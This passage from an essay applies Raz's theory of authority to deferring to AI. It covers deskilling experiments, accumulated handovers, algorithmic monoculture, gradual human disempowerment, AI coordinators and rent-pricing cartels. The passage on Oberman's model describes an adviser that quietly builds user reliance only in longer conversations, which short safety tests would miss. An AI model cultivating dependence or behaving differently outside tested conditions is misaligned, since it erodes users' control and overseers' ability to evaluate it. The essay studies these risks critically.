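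Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. The loss might be a lapse of attention that ends when doctors stop using AI. If so, Marta could regain her skill with little effort, and the baseline of regainable skill would be close to the skill she started with.

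But the Norwegian trial is a weak test of whether experienced doctors lose skill by relying on AI. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The results are also consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. For the less experienced doctors, years of extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

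### Do beginners fail to gain it?

Experiments with learners give clearer results, though they are about skills that people never acquired. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The researchers assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without help. Those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the book group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam.

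An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the ordinary chatbot gave the correct answer 51% of the time. Students working from their books earned about 28% of the marks on the same problems. Deferring to the chatbot was therefore justified if the aim was to get the practice problems right, but the aim was to learn mathematics, so deferring was a mistake. The students who used the chatbot also didn't think they had learned less. People in their position can't apply Raz's condition correctly, because they are mistaken about how well they would do on their own.

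In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, that half scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to spot a bad answer. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

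Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven people asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

Liu and colleagues ran larger experiments with the same weakness. In one, 585 people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, and the researchers then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had started with the assistant solved 71%, and those who never had it solved 77%. In an earlier version of the experiment, people who had started with the assistant also skipped more problems, but in this one the difference in skipping could have been chance.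 Those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people who had the assistant and said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group without one. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they were probably more motivated or more able to start with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

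*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated assistant for help more often when requests were cheaper, and those who asked did worse after the assistant was removed.

In some older studies, AI help did not harm learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator later did as well without it as beginners who had trained without one. They did slightly better a week later, though that difference could be due to chance. Their training included tasks in which they modified code by hand. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024, 274 participants), people who practised mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while people without help improved by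 less than 2%. Both results are consistent with the Turkish trial, in which the harm came from a chatbot that would simply give the answer.

Nearly all of these experiments measured performance within minutes or hours of a short session, so they don't show how much skill people lose or fail to gain over years. Most also used chatbots, and Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which can do a whole task without questions from the user, to reduce learning more.

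### When giving up a skill is reasonable

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI to spot polyps may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation, compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only when hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that evidence from earlier technologies mostly goes against fears of skill loss.

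Giving up arithmetic is reasonable because calculators have several advantages. A calculator is far more accurate than its user ever was, so it would pass Raz's test on any baseline. It doesn't change overnight, and if it breaks, the user has another on their phone. People who rely on one also keep much of their ability to spot a bad answer. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 and sees 3,990 can tell that the answer should be about 400 and that they probably hit an extra key.

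Autopilot has fewer of these advantages. It flies well, but it can hand control back to the pilots at a bad moment, and they can't switch to another autopilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore recommended that pilots limit their use of it, as Bastani and colleagues mention.

The comparison with calculators is weaker still for the Polish doctors. Their detection rate with AI was, if anything, lower than before they had it, so it isn't clear that they got something better than what they lost. Marta's case is worse, because her AI was less accurate than she was, its supplier can update it at any time, and most of its errors stay hidden. If she had swapped her skill for an AI that was right about 99% of claims and that the company regularly tested, her position would be much more like that of someone with a calculator. She might still miss being good at something, but that concern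 falls under the independence condition.

### Remedies

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation without AI and measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. Suppose Marta's AI improves until it judges 85% of claims correctly, and that she could keep her own accuracy at 80% by judging one claim in ten herself. Her company would then make about 5 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 claims. But when the AI is unavailable or untrustworthy, she would get 15 more claims right per 100 than if her accuracy had fallen to 65%. The practice therefore increases the total number of correct decisions if she has to do without the AI on more than about 33 claims in 1,000.

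Nobody knows whether one case in ten would be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection still fell. If using AI caused that fall, switching it off some of the time didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would give doctors that feedback without putting patients at risk.

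Another remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Marta would keep practising, and the company would have a record of how often she and the AI disagree, which would help it judge the AI. But she would lose most of the time that the AI was supposed to save, so the company might ask for her answer first only on a random sample of claims. She might also start giving careless answers because she knew the AI would answer too. The remedy suits colonoscopy less well because the AI marks growths while the doctor is looking. The success of the hint-giving tutor in Turkey suggests that making people do some of the thinking first can help, but none of these experiments tested this remedy.

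The company could instead let most of its staff defer and keep a small group of trained checkers who work without AI. If the checkers investigated about 160 claims thoroughly enough to establish the truth, they would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the AI's accuracy from 75% to 65%. Everyone else could then rely on them to judge how accurate the AI is. But the checkers couldn't catch a wrong answer about a claim they never looked at, so Marta would still need enough skill to know which claims to send them.

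A company would also need a way to find and train checkers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even if only one has learned the skill, and its results suggest that contests in which people work without AI can help tell them apart. A company could use similar tests to choose its checkers. But today's experts became good by doing ordinary work as beginners, which is the work AI is most likely to take over. To have checkers in ten years, the company would have to pay some beginners to judge claims even though they would be slower than the AI and, for a while, less accurate.

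## Can many reasonable deferrals add up to giving up control?

Marta handed one kind of decision to an AI system, but people who use AI heavily hand over many kinds. Raz's two conditions apply to one matter at a time. In his 2006 article, however, he wrote that we are not fully ourselves if "agents, automata, or superiors" take too many of our decisions.

"Too many" refers to a total, so judging each matter separately can't show whether someone has handed over too many. Someone might have good reason to let AI systems choose their route to work, pension fund, meals and replies to colleagues, without any one of these making the total too large. Raz's phrase also covers more than authority, because it includes agents, who act for a client, and automatons, which need no standing, as well as superiors, who give orders. So people can have this problem even if their AI systems only advise them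 or carry out their wishes.

Raz also asked how much people should judge at once when they apply his conditions. This unit of assessment could be one directive, one subject such as drug safety, or everything a person has handed over. Quigley argued that non-experts can sometimes see that a single directive is mistaken. He thinks Raz's unit is too large, and calls exempting experts subject by subject "not sufficiently piecemeal". The remark about automata suggests that the unit can also be too small.

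Critics often complain that the service conception justifies too much authority. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) replies that Raz did set substantive limits on what an authority may decide, though "reluctantly and equivocally". A cap on the total number of deferrals would be a further limit, but saying that there can be "too many" doesn't specify where that cap lies.

### Two hundred handovers

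Suppose Nadia runs a bakery that involves 200 kinds of decision, such as how much flour to order, what to charge for a loaf, and who works on Saturdays. An AI system makes each of them a little better than she does, which is worth 1 unit a year on the matter in hand. But each handover also makes her do slightly worse on each of the other 199 matters, at a cost of 0.01 units. If she compares results on the matter in hand, every handover passes. Together, they leave her worse off:

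200 × 1 − 200 × 199 × 0.01 = 200 − 398 = −198

The small losses include skill, which the experiments on deskilling suggest people can lose or fail to gain. If Nadia stops ordering flour, she no longer hears from the miller about the harvest, and she sets her prices a little less well. Each system also takes some of her attention, because it sends alerts and needs checking. She loses bargaining power, since a software company that knows she would struggle to leave can charge her more. Taking decisions back also becomes harder as her records move into the company's format and the employee who used to plan the shifts retires.

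The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If each small loss were 0.005 instead of 0.01, Nadia would gain 1 unit overall. The example shows that harmless-looking losses can outweigh real gains, but not that they usually do.

Raz could reply that Nadia's other decisions give her reasons too, so she should count everything that a handover affects. She would then reject her first handover, because it gains her 1 and loses her 1.99. That seems the right way to apply his normal justification condition, but it isn't enough if the harm from a handover depends on what she has already handed over. Suppose a handover does no harm by itself, because Nadia learns enough from running the rest of the bakery to notice when one system goes wrong. The harm comes when systems rely on each other's outputs, and she loses 0.02 for every pair of matters she has handed over.

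| Matters handed over | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 101 | 101 | 101 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 398 | −198 |

If Nadia assessed each handover on its own, she would approve all 200, even if she took every downside into account. She does best handing over 50 or 51 decisions, and it doesn't matter which ones. Nothing about the flour order makes it the wrong decision to hand over, so she can't find her mistake by examining it more carefully.

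### Can people simply take decisions back?

Someone might say that Nadia hasn't given up control, because she chose each system and can switch any of them off. On Raz's account, people use their own judgement when they choose whom to follow, so choosing 200 good systems is a way of directing her own life. Delegating can also increase a person's control. The head of a chain of bakeries may never order flour, but she has more say over what happens to the business than a baker who does everything himself.

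This is a good reply as long as the head of the chain can tell when a manager is doing badly and can replace them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that a person who is free to ignore an assistant's advice in a single exchange may lose that freedom over a long relationship. In his example, a person asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them usually right and stops checking. A year later, the person can no longer work out the route alone. Their goals haven't changed, but they have got out of the habit of overruling the assistant.

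Oberman models this with a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next by the rule

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and the person starts with no reliance, they follow the advice about 41% of the time after 11 rounds. If the adviser then stopped building reliance, the share would take another 69 rounds to halve. So the person can stop relying on the adviser, but not quickly.

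The model also shows why judging messages one at a time can fail. An adviser can build reliance by recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, and checking how far each message changes behaviour will not catch this. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser that aims to maximise its own reward never cultivates reliance in conversations of fifteen rounds but does in conversations of sixteen, so a safety test of short conversations would miss the problem.

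These are mathematical results, and Oberman doesn't test them on people. His model also leaves out learning from advice, as when a driver guesses from a suggested turn that there must be traffic ahead and picks a different route. And he measures power by what a person could still secure if the adviser worked against them. That is a strict standard for an honest adviser, but it is the relevant one for control, because a person who does well only as long as the adviser stays honest has handed control to the adviser.

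Taking decisions back can fail the same narrow test that handing them over passed. Suppose Nadia has handed over all 200 matters and loses 0.02 units for each pair of them. To decide anything herself again, she would need her own records and someone to keep them, which would take 100 units a year however many decisions she took back. Before subtracting those 100 units, taking back one matter would gain her 2.98 and taking back 150 would gain her 223.5. So if she reviews her systems one at a time, she will keep all of them, though she would be better off taking back 150 matters.

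### When everyone asks the same model

Individual deferrals can also add up across a society. Suppose 1,000 farmers each choose between two varieties of wheat every autumn, and one variety will fail. On their own, each chooses correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so about 250 lose their crop in a typical year. An AI system chooses correctly 90% of the time. If all the farmers follow it, the average number who lose their crop falls to 100 a year, but they all lose it together about one year in ten and nobody does in the other years. A country can probably replace a quarter of its wheat with imports, but replacing all of it would be much harder.

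Each farmer is right to follow the system, because doing so cuts the chance of losing the crop from 25% to 10%. A farmer who went back to choosing alone would lose more crops and make almost no difference to the national harvest. So the farmers can't solve the problem by each applying Raz's test more carefully, because the risk comes from all of them passing it at once.

Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than if they had relied on noisier, independent judges.

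Asking several AI systems helps less than it seems to. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on the same model bet on the answers to questions in a prediction market. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, and the ten agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The standard formula for this equivalent number is N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At these agents' correlation of roughly 0.68, even a million forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

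Using different models reduces shared mistakes, but less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who use AI to rank job applicants and each interview their own top quarter. With 20 employers ranking at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some agreement is desirable, because some applicants really don't suit the job. The simulation was also small, with 60 CVs and 20 models. Kim and colleagues report an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can even help applicants on average, since about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more to choose from. If so, the harm falls mainly on the people whom every employer's model rejects.

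Jo (2026) warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measurements like these depend on which models and questions researchers pick and on how they expect independent models to behave. For example, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent judges would also agree more than 33% of the time. The farmers, however, need to worry only about whether their errors coincide, not why.

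### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to take it. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't ignore what people want for long.

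If AI systems do this work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government also depends on its police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and automated forces would remove that check. Citizens might keep the vote but have less and less influence over what the state does.

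Each decision may be reasonable on its own. A firm that keeps people in charge of its purchasing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that accepts slower administration may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Opting out could also become harder, just as it is already hard to deal with the legal system without a lawyer.

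Raz's test can show that an authority has become illegitimate, but it doesn't give anyone the means to replace it. Laws and institutions that stopped serving people, like the drug law written for the drug companies, would lose their authority but could keep their power. People would no longer have a duty to obey them but might be unable to change them.

Sharma and colleagues, who studied how people hand decisions to Claude, suggest how individual deferrals might add up to giving up control. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If people in such teams hand AI the judgements that depend on their values, and the teams still outperform people working without AI, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds. This is a conjecture, and their data on single conversations can't test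 it.

The most detailed criticism is a set of rough notes called *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. The notes argue that if wages disappear, income will go to the people who own capital, so power would probably end up with a small group of people rather than with AI systems. They estimate that a scenario where AI does what people want but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

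The point about ownership is strong against the claim that all humans will lose power, but it should not reassure most people. Someone who owns no shares and has no say in the state has lost control whether it goes to a machine or to a few dozen executives. The point about time is weaker, because the notes describe a scenario in which people have plenty of time but don't use it. They come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks, and they treat warnings as attacks on their way of life.

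*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, don't explain in enough detail the social mechanisms that are meant to be their contribution. The comparison with rentier states supports this objection. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so a government that needs its citizens' taxes less doesn't always ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues would need to explain which institutions survive such a change and why. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one mechanism, in which institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive, and each time they do so, people become less able to contest the next decision. This is plausible, but it is a prediction that the paper doesn't support with data.

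### Comparing the repairs

The obvious fix is to judge decisions in bundles. If Nadia looked at all 200 matters together, she would see that she was giving up 198 of them and could hand over fewer. But she would need to estimate losses that are almost invisible in any single matter. Large bundles also bring back Quigley's complaint, since a bundle can be a gain overall and still contain several bad handovers. She would have to check each matter as well as the total.

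Reserving some matters that she never delegates is easier, because she doesn't need to measure anything. If only pairs of handed-over matters do harm, reserving 150 of the 200 leaves her with the best possible result. If each handover harms every other matter, the reserve works much less well. She would still lose 49.5 units by handing over the other 50, and she would do slightly worse on all 150 matters she kept, because keeping the right to decide them doesn't protect the skill and attention needed to decide them well.

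Review dates are useful only if Nadia reviews all the handovers together. If she checks each system once a year against her own record on that matter, all 200 will pass every year. A stricter version would end every handover on a fixed date unless she chose to renew it, so that doing nothing returned the decision to her. Oberman considers a related safeguard, clearing the adviser's memory often enough that it has no incentive to build reliance. He also considers capping the adviser's influence, which limits how much control a person can lose. Neither safeguard restores control the person has already lost.

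The last repair is to require that handovers stay reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation that people can reverse in practice from delegation that they have only a nominal right to withdraw. It lists fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching back as ways to keep delegation reversible in practice. Nadia could keep her own records and run the bakery without AI for one week every few months. This would preserve some of her skill, and a software company that knew she could leave would find it harder to overcharge her. She would also discover which decisions she could no longer make while she still had time to relearn how. These measures wouldn't give her back the attention that the systems take up, and they would cost money every year.

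For one person, reversibility seems the best of these repairs, because it doesn't depend on estimating tiny losses and it ensures that she can always take decisions back. It is harder to sustain across a society. A bakery that pays for fallbacks has to charge more for bread than one that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on firms and countries. They think limits on AI will serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the incentive to get around a limit grows with its cost, and countries that adopt limits on their own may fall behind those that don't.

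Reversibility also doesn't address their main concern. A government could keep the ability to bring back human soldiers and officials but never need to use it, and they argue that governments stayed responsive because they needed people. A reserve that always required human police and soldiers for the use of force would do more, because the state would still depend on people who could refuse. The state would have to accept slower and probably less effective forces.

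## Can an AI have authority as a coordinator without being wiser?

The 1,000 farmers who followed one AI system's advice about wheat ran a risk by all doing the same thing. But when people need to act together, they can do better by following a single source, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. Raz's examples include a rescue at an accident and the law of the road.

### Four helpers and four jobs

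Suppose a car has crashed on a country road and four strangers stop to help. In a draft paper, *Authority and Control*, Viehoff (2025) describes a similar emergency, in which a leader sends one bystander for water and another for medication, and tells a third to watch an injured person's bleeding and a fourth to contact the emergency services. If the four strangers each picked one of these jobs independently at random, they would cover all four only about 9% of the time (24 of 256 possible combinations). If someone assigns the jobs and everyone complies, they cover all four every time.

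The leader who hands out the jobs needn't know more about injuries than the other helpers do. Once everyone can see which jobs need doing, any allocation that gives each helper a different job will work. Each helper has a reason to help the victim and acts on it better by following the leader than by choosing a job alone, so the leader meets Raz's normal justification condition. The independence condition is also met, because hardly anyone minds whether they chose to fetch the water themselves. A law that tells everyone to drive on the same side of the road helps drivers in the same way, whether that side is the left or the right.

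An app on the helpers' phones could hand out the jobs just as well. Its messages may not be directives in Raz's sense, but the helpers would have the same reason to act on them.

All of this depends on people following the source. If three helpers comply and the fourth picks one of the four jobs at random, they cover all four only 25% of the time. If nobody complies, even a perfect allocation is useless. However, the helpers need only expect each other to comply. A new traffic law has no followers on the day a government announces it, but drivers will obey it if they think other drivers will.

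Coordination is an odd ground for authority because an AI system that nobody uses can't coordinate anyone, however good its plans are. A mediocre system preinstalled on every phone might, because each person would expect the others to check it. A developer's market share could therefore help its system pass Raz's test.

### Aumann's device

Game theory shows how little a coordinator needs to know. Suppose two farmers, Rosa and Karim, share a well. Each season, without consulting each other, they must decide whether to draw water modestly or heavily. If both draw heavily, the well runs dry. The table gives Rosa's payoff first and Karim's second.

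| | Karim draws modestly | Karim draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa draws modestly | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Rosa draws heavily | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used these payoffs, though his players weren't farmers. The game has three Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In two of them, one farmer draws heavily and the other modestly. In the third, which treats the farmers alike, each chooses at random. If Karim draws modestly with probability p, Rosa can expect:

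- 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p if she draws modestly
- 7p if she draws heavily

These are equal when p = 2/3, and the same is true for Karim. If both draw modestly two-thirds of the time, each can expect 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Both draw heavily and empty the well in one season out of nine.

Suppose a device picks one of the first three outcomes with equal chance, so that it never picks the one where both draw heavily. It privately tells each farmer their own part. As long as Karim obeys, Rosa does better to obey whatever she hears. If she hears "heavy", she knows that Karim heard "modest", so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If she hears "modest", Karim is equally likely to have heard either word, so she can expect (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying. The same goes for Karim as long as Rosa obeys. Each of them averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

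Aumann calls an arrangement like this a correlated equilibrium, because nobody can gain by departing from the suggestions if the others follow them. He points out that no mixture of the Nash equilibria could give both players as much as 5 each. The device has no information about farming or what is good for Rosa, and a six-sided die could replace it.

Whoever sets the odds does need to know the payoffs, however. If the device told both farmers to draw modestly in more than half of the seasons and split the rest evenly between the other two outcomes, a farmer told to draw modestly would do better by drawing heavily. If it tells both to draw modestly in exactly half of the seasons, obeying is no worse than disobeying, and the average payoff rises to 5.25. The designer's knowledge of the payoffs doesn't make the device a better judge in any particular season.

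The device also has to give each farmer only their own instruction. If it announced both, then whenever both were "modest", each farmer would be tempted to draw heavily and get 7 instead of 6. Rosa can know the odds and check them against past seasons, but she can't see Karim's instruction before she acts. Making an AI coordinator fully transparent would therefore lead to a worse result here.

Someone could object that the device is only an adviser, because it gives Rosa evidence of what Karim will probably do. Raz conceded that a financial expert has no authority over a client who, after hearing the advice, knows as much about what to do as the expert does. But the device keeps its advantage over Rosa, because she still doesn't know what Karim heard. So it meets the normal justification condition for a reason that Raz's concession doesn't undermine.

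The objection is right, though, that Rosa can weigh all her reasons, including the payoffs, and still obey, so she doesn't need to exclude any of them. She also has no duty to Karim unless they agreed to use the device or he would be harmed unfairly if she ignored it. The helpers at the roadside do have a duty, because the victim needs them, and the leader's instructions settle what it requires of each of them.

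### What a coordinator can't do

A coordinator picks one of several outcomes that people would go along with, and its choice decides who gets what. If the device always told Rosa to draw heavily and Karim to draw modestly, Rosa would get more.

| Arrangement | Rosa's average | Karim's average |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses at random | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| A public coin toss decides who draws heavily | 4.5 | 4.5 |
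| Aumann's private device | 5 | 5 |
| A device that always favours Rosa | 7 | 2 |

Once Rosa has started obeying the last device, Karim still does best by obeying it too, since he gets 2 instead of 0. So even a grossly lopsided device passes Raz's test if we apply the test to Karim alone and take Rosa's behaviour as given. Raz could reply that directives should also rest on the reasons of everyone subject to them, and that this device ignores Karim's. But that objection is about how the device decides, and Karim will still go thirsty if he disobeys because of it. This leaves open whether a fair procedure matters in its own right.

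The device also works only if nobody gains by disobeying it. Aumann gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If a coin toss decided who defects each time and both players complied, they would average 3, which is better than mutual cooperation. But the player told to cooperate gets 0 by complying and 1 by defecting, so both will defect. A fine of more than 1 for disobedience would solve this, but someone would need the power to collect it.

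Rival coordinators can also undo each other's benefits. Suppose Rosa and Karim buy identical devices from different companies, and the two devices choose independently. Each farmer gets "modest" in two seasons out of three, as often as they would have drawn modestly by choosing at random. They are back to 14/3 each and empty the well in one season out of nine, as if they had bought nothing. At the roadside, suppose two helpers follow one app and two follow another, and each app shares out the four jobs independently. Even if both apps are excellent and everyone obeys, the helpers will cover all four jobs only one time in six.

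### The Habermas machine

An AI system that helps people agree comes close to being a coordinator that isn't wiser than the people it serves. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), describes the system, which is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought political decisions should come out of free discussion. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the winner of a vote simulated from those rankings. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

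More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the UK.

The system only has to predict what people will endorse, so it doesn't have to determine which side of an argument is right. But it isn't a coordinator in the full sense, because its statements weren't instructions and nobody had to act on them. Participants weren't deferring to the system, since they could read its statements and reject them, and they preferred the human mediator's version 44% of the time.

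Suppose instead that a tenants' association must send one letter to the council, and its members agree beforehand to send whichever draft wins. The system would then settle what they do, much like an arbitrator. Since many drafts might be broadly acceptable, it would also settle whose complaint comes first and whose comes last. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by members of the team, considers whether such systems could reduce the tension between wide participation, equal influence and serious discussion, and says that empirical and theoretical problems remain. A preference for a well-written paragraph also doesn't show that people would accept its consequences.

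### Rent-setting software

The same service can harm people outside the group it coordinates. RealPage licenses software that recommends rents to landlords. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish news report, describes a lawsuit by tenants, who alleged that landlords entered their rents and occupancy rates and that the software used this confidential information to advise their competitors, keeping rents artificially high. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

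The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the department holds that businesses can collude by adopting the same pricing tool, even without a backroom deal or direct contact. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting liability. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that the settlement bars RealPage from marketing algorithms that use competitively sensitive information less than a year old or related to active leases, and puts the company under a court-appointed monitor. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge had approved the deal.

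In the tenants' own case, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing, will pay $359.9 million. RealPage isn't part of those settlements, and Realtid reports that the case against it continues. The District of Columbia's separate case against RealPage and several landlords no longer has a trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. California, New York, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed laws on algorithmic pricing.

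Appeal courts disagree about similar software for hotels. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a claim that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through a shared pricing algorithm. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the Third Circuit the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim about Las Vegas hotels that used the same software. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* attributes much of the difference to whether the plaintiffs allege that the software pools competitors' confidential data. Neither court decided whether the hotels had colluded.

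A landlord who thought only about profit might find that the software meets the normal justification condition. If ten landlords with 100 flats each raise rents by $50 a month and keep all their tenants, together they gain $600,000 a year. Each would be tempted to undercut the others, so the plan works only if most of them stick to the recommended rents. Alston & Bird (2026) lists high compliance with an algorithm's recommendations and sharing nonpublic information as raising a company's legal risk, so the compliance that makes the software useful as a coordinator could also be used as evidence against the landlords.

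The tenants lose the same $600,000. Raz's condition covers all the reasons that apply to landlords, including reasons not to exploit tenants and to obey a justified competition law. On that reading, the software has no authority to raise rents, however well it serves the landlords' business. A developer's claim that a system benefits everyone who follows it addresses only part of Raz's test, because the people who pay may not be the ones following it.

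### Authority as control

Viehoff offers a different explanation of why people should follow someone who isn't wiser. On his account, one person has authority over another if it is valuable for the first to control the second's actions simply by telling them what to do, the second has a reason to help bring about that value, and nothing defeats that reason. The control can be valuable to either of them or to someone else.

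His main example is a head chef. If she changes the menu halfway through the evening, she can tell the sous-chef to poach the fish instead of frying it. If he made changes on his own initiative, they would fit the new menu only by luck, unless she kept watching him and adjusting her plans. She doesn't need to be better at cooking fish than he is. Telling him also takes less effort than threatening or bribing him, because she doesn't have to check whether he complied.

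When one repair overruns, a heating company's scheduling agent might rearrange the visits of twelve technicians, all of whom know more about boilers than it does and may know their own districts better too. If each technician departed from the schedule whenever they saw what looked like an improvement, the remaining visits would no longer fit together. Viehoff uses this point to explain why a mistaken directive can bind, arguing that control loses some of its value if it lapses whenever the person subject to it thinks they have spotted a mistake. For a schedule, this seems a better explanation than Raz's, which is that people can't reliably spot the mistakes.

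His account doesn't replace coordination, however. He treats the leader in an emergency as an exception, because the helpers need to fit in with each other and nobody needs that particular person in charge. Some philosophers, including Enoch, would deny that the leader has authority at all, since she changes what the helpers ought to do only by changing what they expect of one another. Viehoff replies that people who give instructions have no reason to care about this difference. A parent who tells a child to stop at the kerb wants the child to stop, and doesn't mind how the instruction gives the child a reason to. That reply seems right about what instructions are for, but it doesn't show that a follower who disobeys has wronged the person who gave the instruction.

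Viehoff also distinguishes having authority from having it legitimately, meaning in a way that isn't morally objectionable. This distinction describes Karim's position better than Raz's test does. Karim ought to draw modestly, given what Rosa will do, but he can reasonably complain about a device that always favours her. Similarly, a rescue app might send a helper to buy water from a shop that paid for the referral, even though there was a free tap nearby. If there was no time to argue, the helper might still have to go, but would have a complaint against the app's developer even if the victim got the water.

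In one of his examples, a woman can't move her body because of illness, and her interest in controlling her surroundings may be strong enough to justify authority over a helper. It isn't clear that any AI system has an interest like that. If an AI's control over people is valuable, it must be valuable for people, and a developer who profits from that control needs some further reason why users should help.

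### When coordination is complete

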